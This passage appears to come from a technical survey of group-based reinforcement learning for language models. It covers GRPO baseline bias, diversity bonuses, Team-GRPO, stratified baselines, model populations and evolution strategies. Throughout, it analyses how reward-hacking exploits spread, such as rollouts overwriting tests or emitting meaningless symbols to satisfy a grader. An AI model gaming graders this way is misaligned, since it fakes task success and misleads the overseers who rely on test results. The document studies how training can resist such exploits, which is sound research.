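$$\mathbb{E}[\,b\,\nabla\log\pi(y)] = b\sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = b\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

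The group mean includes the rollout's own reward, but this is harmless. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) explains that using the group mean instead of the mean of the other K−1 rewards only multiplies the update by (K−1)/K, which adjusting the learning rate can offset.

The proof fails when the other rewards depend on y. For example, DARLING's reward multiplies a pass by the fraction of other rollouts that differ from it. In a group of eight exploits from one niche, every reward is 0. If an honest solution that passes replaces one exploit, it gets a reward of 1, and each remaining exploit gets 1/7 because it now differs from one of the seven other rollouts. The honest solution has raised the other rewards by 1 in total. GRPO subtracts their mean, so the honest solution loses 1/7 of a point for making the group more diverse.

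Gao and colleagues call this effect on the other rollouts the externality. They define two quantities for an answer y:

$$\text{own}(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_i \,\big|\, y_i = y\,\big], \qquad \text{ext}(y) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sum_{j \ne i} r_j \,\Big|\, y_i = y\,\Big]$$

Here own(y) is the average reward of a rollout i whose answer is y, and ext(y) is the average total of the other rewards in its group. On average, each method reinforces y according to own(y) + α·ext(y), with a different α:

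| Method | α | What it maximizes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient of the group's average reward | +1 | The reward of the whole group |
| REINFORCE, an older method without a group baseline | 0 | Each rollout's own reward |
| GRPO without division by σ | −1/(K−1) | Each rollout's lead over the others |

For ordinary rewards, ext(y) is the same for every y and cancels out. For group-dependent rewards, GRPO becomes what Gao and colleagues call a zero-sum tournament, in which a rollout gains by lowering the rewards of others. A designer might reasonably want α = 1 or α = 0, but is unlikely to want a negative value. Anschel and colleagues defended GAPO's use of the group mean by correctly noting that the reward formula doesn't contain the model's weights, but neutrality also requires the baseline to be independent of the rollout.

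### How much of a diversity bonus survives

Suppose each rollout earns a score f plus a bonus for its average distance from the others:

$$r_i = f(y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} d(y_i, y_j)$$

The distance is symmetric, so d(y, y′) = d(y′, y). Let D(y) be the expected distance between y and a random rollout. Then y can expect λD(y) for itself. It also supplies one of the K−1 distances in every other rollout's bonus. Each of those K−1 rollouts gains λD(y)/(K−1) from it, which adds up to another λD(y). The exact gradient therefore gives the bonus a total weight of 2λ, while GRPO gives it

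$$\lambda\left(1 - \frac{1}{K-1}\right) = \lambda\,\frac{K-2}{K-1}, \qquad \text{a surviving share of} \quad \frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}.$$

This share is 0 at K = 2, 1/3 at K = 4 and 3/7 at K = 8. As the group grows, GRPO approaches REINFORCE, which does not account for externalities, so the share approaches one half but never reaches it.

Suppose a group has K = 2 rollouts, one honest and one an exploit, and both pass. Their distance is 1, so each earns 1 + λ. The group mean is also 1 + λ, so both advantages are zero for any λ. Two identical exploits would each earn 1, and their advantages would also be zero. GRPO therefore makes no update whether or not the group contains the honest solution.

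The bonus's loss of weight can determine whether honest attempts survive. In the earlier example, exploits pass 95% of the time and honest attempts 20%. Suppose d is 1 between the two niches and 0 within them, λ = 1, and failed rollouts also receive the bonus. If the bonus kept its full weight, the formulas of Gao and colleagues would give a long-run honest share of 31% at any K, but the shares with GRPO are much lower.

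| K | Surviving share of the bonus | Long-run honest share with GRPO | Multiplier for λ that restores 31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0% | none |
| 4 | 1/3 | 0% | 3 |
| 8 | 3/7 | 6% | 2.33 |
| 16 | 7/15 | 10% | 2.14 |

Gao and colleagues tested such predictions on the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B. It chose among four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, with a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. At K = 2, GRPO put all the probability on the best option, even with λ = 5. With λ = 1, it put 88% on that option at K = 4 and 80% at K = 8. An unbiased method gave the four options roughly 54, 29, 14 and 4% for every K. The theory gives a formula for 12 of the runs, and in each of these the differences from the prediction added up to at most 1.8 percentage points across the four options.

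Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) found a related bias two months earlier in *Sample What You Say*. Their reward trains a model to match a target distribution and already doubles the weight of the pairwise term, which makes up for the ignored externality. Subtracting the group mean still adds a push toward fewer outcomes, with a weight of 1/K. In their groups of 64, this moves the best policy by at most 1.6 percentage points. They also show that giving every rollout the same group-level score has no effect, because subtracting the mean cancels it.

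### Retuning the coefficient

For a symmetric bonus, the simplest correction is to multiply λ by 2(K−1)/(K−2), as in the last column of the table. In the four-option test, tripling λ at K = 4 brought GRPO to nearly the same policy as the unbiased method. At K = 2 the formula divides by zero, and no coefficient works. Changing λ also has no effect in all-pass groups if the program divides by σ, because λ cancels, as shown earlier for DIVER.

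Bonuses multiplied by quality are harder to repair. Let the reward be q(1 + λD), where q is a rollout's quality and D its average distance from the others. A distance d between two rollouts now adds an amount proportional to q₁d to one reward and q₂d to the other. These amounts split into a common part and a difference:

$$q_1 d = \frac{q_1+q_2}{2}\,d + \frac{q_1-q_2}{2}\,d, \qquad q_2 d = \frac{q_1+q_2}{2}\,d - \frac{q_1-q_2}{2}\,d$$

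The difference only moves reward from one rollout to the other, leaving the group's total unchanged, so the exact gradient gives it a weight of 0 and the common part a weight of 2. GRPO at K = 8 gives the difference a weight of 8/7 and the common part 6/7. Raising λ increases both weights, so it can't correct their ratio.

At K = 2, the advantages depend only on the difference between the two rollouts' rewards, and the first rollout's advantage is ½(q₁ − q₂)(1 + λd). If an exploit passes and an honest attempt fails, with λ = 2 and d = 1, their advantages are +1.5 and −1.5, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 without a bonus. The bonus triples the penalty on the honest attempt because the two rollouts differ.

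How much this matters depends on the group size and the measure. With graded quality and continuous distances, Gao and colleagues calculated that the best coefficient reaches 11% of the achievable objective at K = 2, 89% at K = 4 and 96% at K = 8. When the measure only distinguished "same" from "different", retuning the coefficient closed almost all of the gap at K = 4 and above.

### Team-GRPO

Team-GRPO, the remedy that Gao and colleagues propose, credits each rollout with what it adds to the group. Let R(G) be the total reward of group G, and let R(G∖y_i) be the total after removing rollout i and recomputing the other rewards without it. The advantage is

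$$A_i = R(G) - \frac{K}{K-1}\,R(G \setminus y_i).$$

The second term doesn't depend on y_i, so subtracting it as a baseline adds no bias. With pairwise distances, computing it only requires deleting one row and column from the existing distance matrix, but a judge that scores whole groups needs extra calls. When K = 2, removing one rollout leaves no pair to measure, so the method estimates the baseline from the remaining rollout and the rest of the batch.

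The following table returns to a group of seven passing exploits and one honest attempt, with DARLING's reward and no division by σ.

| Honest attempt | Honest, GRPO | Each exploit, GRPO | Honest, Team-GRPO | Each exploit, Team-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | +0.75 | −0.11 | +2.00 | −0.29 |
| Fails | −0.13 | +0.02 | +1.00 | −0.14 |

The failed attempt receives no reward itself, but it raises the exploits' diversity scores. Team-GRPO credits the attempt for this increase, while GRPO penalizes it. Correcting the baseline can therefore reinforce a rare honest strategy even when it fails, which none of the rewards in the previous section did.

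But a rollout gets this credit for being different, whether or not it is honest. A failed rollout of random text would also get +1 if the descriptor put it outside the exploit niche, much as DIVER produced long, wrong answers when those earned a bonus. A lone exploit that passes among seven honest solutions would get +2. Removing the bias doesn't prevent this, because an unbiased estimate accurately follows the diversity objective, which doesn't favor honest solutions.

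*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) is meant to let failed attempts benefit in this way. In its example, an agent should keep refining a promising algorithm after the first versions fail the tests. The method samples N rollouts, forms many smaller sets of n from them, and scores each set by its average reward times its diversity. A rollout's advantage is the average advantage of the sets that contain it. This estimate is also unbiased, but N must be larger than n, so the method can't score pairs when there are only two rollouts.

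*SetPO* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) likewise measures how much a group's diversity falls when it removes a rollout. It adds the result to the advantage after GRPO divides by σ, so λ doesn't cancel in all-pass groups. On six mathematics benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 47.2% with GRPO to 52.8%.

Team-GRPO's estimates are noisier than GRPO's. In exact calculations, their variance was 1.1 to 2.1 times that of a standard leave-one-out baseline for groups of four or more, and 5.3 times for groups of three. Using more prompts per step reduces the variance but leaves GRPO's bias unchanged.

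The correction doesn't suit every diversity reward. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the group's total reward fixed and divides it among the passing rollouts according to how much each adds to the group's variety. If seven identical exploits and one unrelated honest solution pass, one setting of the formula gives each exploit 0.86 and the honest solution 2, for a total of 8. Because the total never depends on variety, Team-GRPO would remove the diversity effect from this reward, while GRPO slightly strengthens it. A designer therefore has to decide first whether the group's total is the right quantity to maximize. The fixed total counts every exploit that passes, although the paper presents it as a protection against reward hacking.

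### Split credit and fitness sharing

Gao and colleagues also calculated where GRPO ends up under a reward they call split credit. All rollouts that earn the same unit of reward divide it equally, so the group's total is the number of different correct answers. This is fitness sharing in which each niche's reward is divided by the number of its passing members. GRPO reached 61% of Team-GRPO's total at K = 2 and 100% at K = 4 and K = 8. It fell short at K = 2 because two passing rollouts get zero advantage whether they are in different niches and earn 1 each or share a niche and earn ½ each.

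The perfect scores at K = 4 and K = 8 may not carry over to exploits. In that calculation, an answer's reward is fixed once the group is known, whereas an honest strategy may pass only some of the time. Applying the formulas to the earlier pass rates, 95% for exploits and 20% for honest attempts, gives these long-run exploit shares:

| K | REINFORCE | GRPO | Team-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 84% |
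| 8 | 75% | 80% | 32% |
| 16 | 57% | 58% | 25% |

The REINFORCE column matches the shares calculated earlier from expected rewards alone. GRPO's bias adds only a few percentage points to them. Team-GRPO gives a very different result because one passing exploit earns its niche's unit of reward and further exploits add nothing, so the other rollouts are more useful in the niche that often fails. At K = 8, GRPO covers an average of 1.28 of the two niches and Team-GRPO covers 1.63, so GRPO reaches 78% of the optimum here.

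Honest attempts benefit in this example because they are the less reliable niche. If the exploit passed less often than honest attempts, Team-GRPO would give it the larger share. Splitting the exploit into several niches would also help it, as in the earlier calculations.

Larger groups don't always bring GRPO closer to the optimum. Under Poly-EPO's reward, Gao and colleagues found that GRPO fell from 67% of the optimum at K = 2 to 44% at K = 8, because it settled on a single correct strategy.

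### Experiments on opinions and open-ended questions

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answer distributions from many countries. The model had to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country, so that repeated sampling would reproduce that country's distribution. Training took 200 steps of 256 rollouts each. The table gives the squared error on 510 new questions. The untrained model's error was 0.197, and REINFORCE reduced it to 0.131.

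| Method | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Poly-EPO, scoring pairs | cannot run | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

At K = 2, GRPO did much worse than the untrained model. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of its samples gave the same answer. The theory predicted this collapse before the run. The tie between Poly-EPO and Team-GRPO was also expected, since both estimate the same gradient.

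The second experiment used NoveltyBench, which collects ten answers to each open-ended prompt. It counts the distinct answers and computes a utility score that credits good answers only if they are new. The training reward was quality times (1 + λD) with λ = 2, and the results are averages over three runs.

| Model | Utility | Distinct answers out of 10 | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
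| Untrained | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, K = 2 | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 2 | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 8 | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

Team-GRPO lowered the quality of single answers by 0.53 points at K = 2 and 0.37 at K = 8. This loss comes from the bias the designer chose by rewarding good and varied sets of answers rather than the best single answer. When asked for a random prime below 50, the GRPO model gave 23 in seven of ten samples, while the Team-GRPO model gave six different primes.

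Raising the diversity weight λ from 1 to 2 made GRPO's answers less diverse at K = 2, as the formula for quality-weighted bonuses predicts. The number of distinct answers fell from 3.19 to 2.65 with GRPO but rose from 4.01 to 4.56 with Team-GRPO. When a separate judge model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was used, Team-GRPO also had more distinct answers and higher utility than GRPO at both group sizes.

These experiments are good evidence that Team-GRPO optimizes a diversity reward better than GRPO, especially in small groups, but neither experiment involved a grader that a model could exploit.

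### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by σ doesn't remove the baseline's bias. At K = 2, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, and the error in the opinion experiment was nearly the same with it (0.508) as without it (0.491). At K = 4, the division raised the error slightly, from 0.181 to 0.207.

Dividing by σ also amplifies noise, which is why Li and colleagues left it out of DARLING. They treat a reward as a rollout's true value plus measurement noise. The division gives every group's rewards the same spread, so when the true values in a group are close together, differences that are mostly noise produce advantages as large as those in other groups. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in groups of eight, with and without the division. They measured quality by win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers, and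 diversity by the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench.

| Reward | Win rate, with σ | Win rate, without | Distinct answers, with σ | Distinct answers, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% | 52.6% | 2.08 | 2.28 |
| DARLING | 51.6% | 55.2% | 3.35 | 5.49 |

The untrained model gave 5.28 distinct answers, so DARLING preserved its diversity only without dividing by σ. Gao and colleagues also left out that division but got a less favorable result from GRPO at K = 8, possibly because their reward still gives a redundant answer full credit for its quality, while DARLING's reward falls to zero if all answers are equivalent. The two experiments also used different models and distance measures.

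On mathematics with pass-or-fail rewards, removing the division by σ barely changed plain GRPO's average pass@1, which was 23.4% with it and 23.5% without. But multiplying by a diversity score turns a pass-or-fail reward into a graded one, and the score can be wrong. DARLING's classifier for mathematics agreed with its reference labels on 89% of test pairs. A group of eight rollouts has 28 pairs, so about three would be mislabeled at that rate. If all eight used the same exploit, those mistakes would be the only differences between their rewards, and dividing by σ would turn them into a full-sized update.

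*Creative Priming* (2026), published in the same month as the analysis by Gao and colleagues, still used standard GRPO with both the group mean and the division by σ. It trained models on DARLING's reward and a similar one based on embedding distance.

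## Using separate groups, islands or populations of models

Diversity rewards change each rollout's total reward but keep all rollouts in one competition. Evolutionary algorithms can also protect a minority by letting candidates compete only with similar ones. An unusual candidate with low fitness then survives because the algorithm never compares it with the fitter majority. In GRPO, a designer can restrict which rollouts are compared within a group, sample separate groups with different prompts, or train several models in parallel.

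### Crowding, speciation and islands

Crowding restricts which candidate a new one can replace. Kenneth De Jong introduced it in a 1975 doctoral thesis, *An Analysis of the Behavior of a Class of Genetic Adaptive Systems*. For each new candidate, the algorithm draws a few existing ones at random and replaces whichever is most similar to the newcomer. If the draw contains no close relative, the newcomer displaces a member of another niche. Samir Mahfoud's *Crowding and Preselection Revisited* (1992) led to a version without the random draw, known as deterministic crowding:

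1. Pair the members of the population at random as parents.
2. Recombine and mutate each pair to make two children.
3. Match each child with the parent it resembles more.
4. Replace that parent if the child is fitter.

Speciation sorts the population into species that reproduce separately. A well-known version comes from Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen's *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002). Their algorithm compares each new network with one representative of every species and assigns it to the first species that is close enough. It then applies fitness sharing, dividing each network's fitness by the size of its species, and gives each species offspring in proportion to its total adjusted fitness. It picks parents mostly within a species, so networks compete mainly with others of their own species.

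An island model splits the population into subpopulations that evolve separately for a fixed number of generations. Neighboring islands then exchange copies of some candidates (migration), and the cycle repeats. James Cohoon and colleagues described an early version in *Punctuated Equilibria* (1987). The model doesn't need to measure similarity between candidates, because it groups them by the island where they arose. This also means that an exploit and a legitimate solution can compete on the same island.

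GRPO has no stored candidates to replace, so crowding has no direct counterpart, but the restricted comparison carries over easily.

### A separate baseline for each strategy

Suppose a group has 16 rollouts. Twelve are exploits that pass, and four are honest attempts, one of which passes. The group mean is 13/16 = 0.8125. If the program instead computes separate means for exploits and honest attempts, the means are 1 and 0.25. The advantages before division by σ are as follows.

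| Rollouts | Number | One baseline | Separate baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits that pass | 12 | +0.1875 | 0 |
| Honest success | 1 | +0.1875 | +0.75 |
| Honest failures | 3 | −0.8125 | −0.25 |
| Total for honest attempts | 4 | −2.25 | 0 |

With one baseline, the update reinforces the honest attempt that passed but still pushes the policy away from honest attempts overall. Separate baselines remove the effect of the exploits, so the policy learns which honest attempts work without moving away from honest work as a whole.

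Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stratified GRPO*, developed this method for models that answer questions with a search engine. They sort rollouts into strata, for example by the number of searches, and show that the usual advantage has two parts:

$$r_i - \bar r = (r_i - \bar r_k) + (\bar r_k - \bar r)$$

Here r̄_k is the mean reward in the rollout's own stratum k. The second part is the same for every member of a stratum, and separate baselines remove it. In the example, it is 0.25 − 0.8125 = −0.5625 for each honest attempt, which accounts for the total of −2.25.

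Zhu and colleagues call the second part a bias, but with a sound grader it does useful work. Let p_k be the probability of strategy k and μ_k its pass rate. By the product rule, the gradient of the overall pass rate is

$$\nabla \sum_k p_k\,\mu_k = \underbrace{\sum_k p_k\,\nabla\mu_k}_{\text{improving each strategy}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \mu_k\,\nabla p_k}_{\text{shifting between strategies}}$$

Zhu and colleagues prove that, on average, the update with separate baselines contains only terms of the first kind, each divided by the stratum's standard deviation if the program normalizes. The second kind moves probability toward strategies that pass more often, which helps when the grader is right but causes the takeover when the grader is flawed.

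Separate baselines therefore stop the takeover without reversing it, whereas fitness sharing shrinks an overcrowded niche. If honest attempts make up 25% of rollouts when the method starts, the reward does not directly raise or lower that share. The honest attempts should improve, but the trained model would still exploit the grader about three quarters of the time. An unreliable exploit would improve too, because its successes would be scored against its failures. Shares can still drift under separate baselines, since training one strategy changes weights that the others use.

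The method works only if honest attempts still appear and some pass while others fail. Assuming that 20% of honest attempts pass, the table shows how often a group of 16 contains both an honest success and an honest failure, which is the condition for any honest attempt to get a nonzero advantage.

| Exploit share | Groups with mixed honest results |
|---|---|
| 50% | 81% |
| 75% | 54% |
| 93% | 12% |
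| 99% | 0.4% |

An honest attempt that is alone in its group always gets an advantage of zero because its own reward is the baseline. It at least avoids the large penalty it would get for failing in a group where exploits pass.

Sorting mistakes can reinforce exploits. If the descriptor misses one of the 12 exploits and places it with the honest attempts, the honest baseline rises from 0.25 to 0.4. The misplaced exploit then gets an advantage of +0.6, more than three times what it would get under a shared baseline, because it is compared with low-scoring honest attempts. The honest attempts' advantages sum to −0.6. Training would therefore favor the exploit variants that the descriptor fails to recognize.

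Small strata also produce noisy estimates. Zhu and colleagues therefore average the separate and shared advantages, but this brings back some of the pressure between strategies. In the group of 16, after division by σ, the honest attempts' advantages total −5.76 under the shared baseline and would total −2.88 under an equal blend.

Their experiments used two versions of Qwen2.5-3B and seven question-answering benchmarks. The average scores were as follows.

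| Model | GRPO | Separate baselines | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33.3% | 36.7% | 41.6% |
| Instruction-tuned | 29.2% | 39.9% | 40.5% |

With the blend, the models learned to search about 2.5 times per question, while the base model trained with GRPO stayed at about one search. The models were rewarded for matching the known answer, so the results show that separate baselines can preserve a strategy that starts out weak, but they don't test a strategy that cheats. The rise in searches also shows that the mixture can change in practice, through either the shared part of the blend or the common weights.

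### Asking for a strategy in the prompt

Sorting finished rollouts only helps if the policy still produces the rare strategy. A designer can instead prompt the policy to use it. *The Model Knows Another Way* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics with a method called PSRA. The researchers clustered a model's internal representations of its own solutions and turned the clusters into short instructions. Five of these instructions reliably changed how the model worked: solving step by step, setting up equations, applying a known formula, working backward from the answer, and comparing the problem with a slightly altered one. Together with the plain prompt, they give six versions of every problem.

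PSRA samples two rollouts from each version, then adds an average of ten more per problem, giving them to the versions where they are most likely to produce a mix of passes and failures. It estimates the chance of a pass from the observed results and an expected pass rate, which counts as much as four observed rollouts. If the expected rate is 50% and both rollouts fail, the next one has a 33% chance of passing and making the group informative. If the expected rate is 90% and both pass, the next one has a 7% chance of failing. PSRA would therefore give few extra rollouts to a version in which an exploit always passes.

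Each version has its own baseline, so PSRA groups rollouts by the prompt they received and not by what they did. Users will give the trained model the plain prompt, however, so the method has to carry over what it learns from the other versions. It computes the update as if the answer had come from the plain prompt and multiplies the advantage by an importance correction:

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid \text{plain prompt})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid \text{prompt with strategy})}$$

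If an answer is five times as likely with the instruction as without it, w is 0.2. PSRA keeps w between 0.5 and 2, so this answer gets a weight of 0.5. The limit biases the estimate, but without it, a good answer that the plain prompt almost never produces would barely affect the update. A second loss term trains the policy on the strategy prompt so that the instruction keeps working. Under ordinary GRPO, some instructions lost their effect before the model had adopted the strategy on its own.

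Cui and colleagues compared GRPO and PSRA using 22 rollouts per problem for each. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average accuracy on mathematics was 33.9% before training, 34.6% after GRPO and 36.9% after PSRA. PSRA also solved 26% of the problems that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts, compared with 17% for GRPO. With five generic instructions, such as "make a plan first", the figure was 19%. Much of the benefit therefore came from choosing strategies that suited the model.

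To counter exploits, one version of the prompt could tell the model to solve the problem without touching the tests. This could bring back honest attempts after they have disappeared under the plain prompt, provided the policy still follows the instruction. If it doesn't, grouping by prompt gives no protection. Suppose four rollouts receive the honest instruction, three try to solve the problem and fail, and the fourth overwrites the tests. The exploit gets an advantage of +1.73 and each honest attempt gets −0.58. The importance correction would then reinforce the exploit under the plain prompt too. A program could prevent this by checking what each rollout did and removing those that broke the instruction.

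Even when all the rollouts follow the instruction, their advantages sum to zero. If their importance corrections are also similar, the update mainly trains the model to favor successful honest attempts over failed ones when given the plain prompt. It doesn't directly train the model to be honest more often.

### Several models that repel each other

Training several models separately keeps an exploit from spreading through shared weights. In *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026) also add a force that pushes the models apart. Their method, RePPO, trains five adapters (small sets of extra weights) on top of one frozen language model. It uses PPO, an older method with a critic, instead of GRPO.

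The method starts from an objective that adds up the members' quality and subtracts a penalty for overlap:

$$S = \sum_n f_n - \sum_{i<j} \sqrt{f_i f_j}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert b_i - b_j\rVert^2}{\ell^2}\right)$$

Here f_n is a member's quality, b_n is its average behavior on the chosen descriptors, and ℓ sets how far the repulsion reaches. Two members with a quality of 1 together score 1 if they behave identically, 1.63 if their behaviors are ℓ apart, and almost 2 if their behaviors are far apart.

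Following this objective exactly can make a weak member worse. If two members behave identically and one is more than four times as good, lowering the weaker one's quality raises the objective, because the penalty falls faster than the quality. This would happen to an honest member with a 20% pass rate beside an exploiting member with a 100% pass rate if the descriptor were the same for both. Hedayatian and colleagues saw this reversal destabilize training, so RePPO always gives the task reward its full weight and only adds a capped push toward different behavior.

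Training used mathematics problems and four descriptors of writing style: Python code, explicit checking, LaTeX symbols and markdown formatting. The table compares RePPO with five independently trained adapters. The effective number of styles can range from 1 to 5.

| Model | Accuracy, independent | Accuracy, RePPO | Styles, independent | Styles, RePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.3% | 41.3% | 1.04 | 1.85 |
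| Granite-4.1-3B | 56.0% | 55.0% | 1.03 | 2.57 |

The independent adapters ended up nearly alike on these descriptors. Isolation alone may therefore not produce much variety when all members start from the same model and train on the same reward. Repulsion lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, but Hedayatian and colleagues acknowledge that the differences were mostly in presentation rather than strategy.

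RePPO doesn't copy answers or weights between adapters, so an exploit found by one doesn't spread directly to the rest, though each can still find it independently. A descriptor that measured how often an adapter overwrites the tests could push some adapters away from the exploit, but the task reward would keep pulling them toward it. The repulsion also vanishes when two adapters behave identically, so it could not separate five adapters that had all adopted the exploit completely.

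Training members of a population to behave differently can also lead to new exploits. In the video game Seaquest, independently trained policies all stayed near the sea floor. In four of five RePPO runs, the best policy worked just below the surface and scored higher than any of the independently trained policies. The same kind of search could find a flaw in a grader that a single model would miss.

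### Smaller models as explorers

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO*, pass rollouts in one direction, from a small model to a larger one. They had noticed that small models often catch up with larger ones when allowed many attempts. On competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model overtook the 8-billion-parameter version at 32 samples. Their method, S2L-PO, starts by taking all rollouts from a frozen small model. The small model's share then falls steadily to zero by the middle of training, after which the large model trains only on its own rollouts.

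Pairing a 1.7-billion-parameter explorer with an 8-billion-parameter learner raised accuracy from 15.0% with GRPO to 23.8% on AIME 2024, and from 12.1% to 22.5% on AIME 2025. When Xu and colleagues filtered the small model's rollouts to be no more diverse than the large model's, the scores fell to 14.7% and 12.0%, which is good evidence that the variety caused the gain. Their evidence that the rollouts vary in strategy is weaker. In 64 samples per problem, 58% of the smallest model's final answers were distinct, compared with 48% for a 14-billion-parameter model. But each AIME problem has only one correct answer, so the extra variety is mostly different mistakes.

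A frozen explorer is useful against exploits because training can't increase its rate of cheating. If it was honest at the start, it keeps producing honest attempts. But S2L-PO puts both models' rollouts in one group with one baseline, which can make the problem worse.

Suppose the large model has come to rely on an exploit. All eight of its rollouts pass by cheating, while the small model makes eight honest attempts, two of which pass. The group mean is 10/16 = 0.625.

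| Rollouts | Shared baseline | Separate baseline for each model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 exploits from the large model | +0.375 each | 0 |
| 2 honest successes from the small model | +0.375 each | +0.75 each |
| 6 honest failures from the small model | −0.625 each | −0.25 each |

Without the explorer, all the rollouts would pass and the update would be zero. The explorer's failures make the update nonzero, and it then reinforces every exploit. Giving each model its own baseline prevents this. The learner would then get a signal only from the honest attempts, although how strongly it responds depends on how the program corrects for answers that the large model would rarely write.

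The large model can also learn an exploit from the small one, and its rate of cheating can then rise even though the small model's stays fixed. If 1% of the small model's 256 rollouts per step are exploits, the large model gets two or three examples at every step, and on hard problems each may be the only pass in its group. In the Countdown-Code experiments described earlier, fine-tuning data with 1.2% cheats led some models to cheat heavily once reinforcement learning began, which suggests that a rate this low is enough to matter.

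The small model also can't remain the only source of rollouts. When Xu and colleagues never handed sampling over to the large model, accuracy rose quickly at first and then declined, which they attribute to the growing gap between the two models. But because S2L-PO stops sampling from the small model halfway through, it would also lose that model's honest attempts, possibly before the exploit appears. An obvious variant would keep a few small-model rollouts throughout, with their own baseline, but Xu and colleagues didn't test it.

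### Islands with migration

In a full island model, several models would train separately and occasionally exchange rollouts or weights. None of the experiments in this section did this, but simple calculations show how migration could affect an exploit.

Suppose an exploit has a 50% chance of taking over any one island, independently of the others. With five isolated islands, the chance that it takes over all of them is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so at least one honest model will probably survive. The chance that it takes over at least one island is 97%. The benefit of isolation depends on the exploit being hard to find. In the LeetCode experiment with Qwen3-4B, the exploit took over in every run, so it would probably have taken over all five islands.

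Migration based on proxy reward would undo most of this protection. If each round replaces the lowest-scoring island with a copy of the highest-scoring one, an island that has learned an exploit and has the top score would replace the other four in four rounds. Exchanging rollouts is slower but has a similar effect, because an imported exploit that passes more often than honest attempts gets a larger advantage on average.

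A designer could let islands exchange only solutions that pass a stricter check, or send rollouts only to strata of the same kind. Without such a check, less frequent migration delays an exploit's spread but doesn't prevent it. Running several models also multiplies the compute needed for training.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) use a population of models that exists for only one step. The algorithm makes N copies of the current model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and measures the average reward of every copy on a batch of prompts. It then moves the original weights θ toward the noise that did well:

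$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n, \qquad Z_n = \frac{R_n - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

Here ε_n is the noise in copy n before scaling, R_n is that copy's reward, and α is the learning rate. R̄ and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of the N rewards.

For example, if four copies of a single weight have noise of +1, +0.5, −0.5 and −1 and receive rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the mean reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.16. The values of Z are then +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. The average of Z times the noise is +0.79, so the weight increases by 0.79α. The algorithm uses much less memory than GRPO because it doesn't need backpropagation, which GRPO uses to compute gradients.

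Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied evolution strategies to all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 copies per step (*Evolution Strategies at Scale*). Each copy always chose its most probable next token, so differences in reward came from the weights, not from random sampling.

Evolution strategies (ES) compare copies of a model over many prompts, whereas GRPO compares answers to one prompt. A prompt that every copy passes adds nothing to the differences in reward, but other prompts can still provide a signal. If every copy exploits every prompt, all rewards are equal and learning stops, as in GRPO.

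An exploit found by one copy can spread to the rest, because the next generation starts from the updated weights. Suppose one of 30 copies finds an exploit and scores 1, while the others score 0.2. The exploiting copy's z-score is +5.39. With the learning rate that Qiu and colleagues used, half the size of the noise, its term in the update moves the original model about 9% of the way toward that copy. Whether this small move preserves any of the exploit depends on how sensitive the exploit is to changes in the weights.

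### The claim that evolution strategies exploit rewards less

Qiu and colleagues report that ES was less prone to reward hacking than GRPO. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers. The reward was the negative of the difference in length between the model's answer and a known short answer, so for "Name one primary color" the target was the length of "Red". The reward didn't check whether the answer was correct or contained words.

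The researchers ran GRPO with four KL penalty weights and ES with no penalty. The rewards in the table evidently come from a rescaled version of the formula, in which higher values are better.

| Method | KL weight | Reward | KL divergence from the original | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | Not observed |
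| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | Not observed |
| ES, smaller noise | none | 0.889 | 0.274 | Not observed |
| ES, larger noise | none | 0.919 | 0.813 | Not observed |

The hacking consisted of short strings of meaningless symbols. ES avoided them over four runs per setting while earning similar or higher rewards. GRPO produced them when trained without a KL penalty, which is a common configuration, but a KL weight of 0.0167 was enough to prevent them, and *DeepSeekMath* had used 0.04. The experiment therefore shows that ES did not need the penalty that GRPO needed on this task, but it does not show that ES resists exploits in general.

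Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. GRPO samples every token at random, so it has many chances to find a symbol that earns reward. ES maximizes the average reward over a neighborhood of weights, so a hack adds much to that average only if it still works after random changes to the model.

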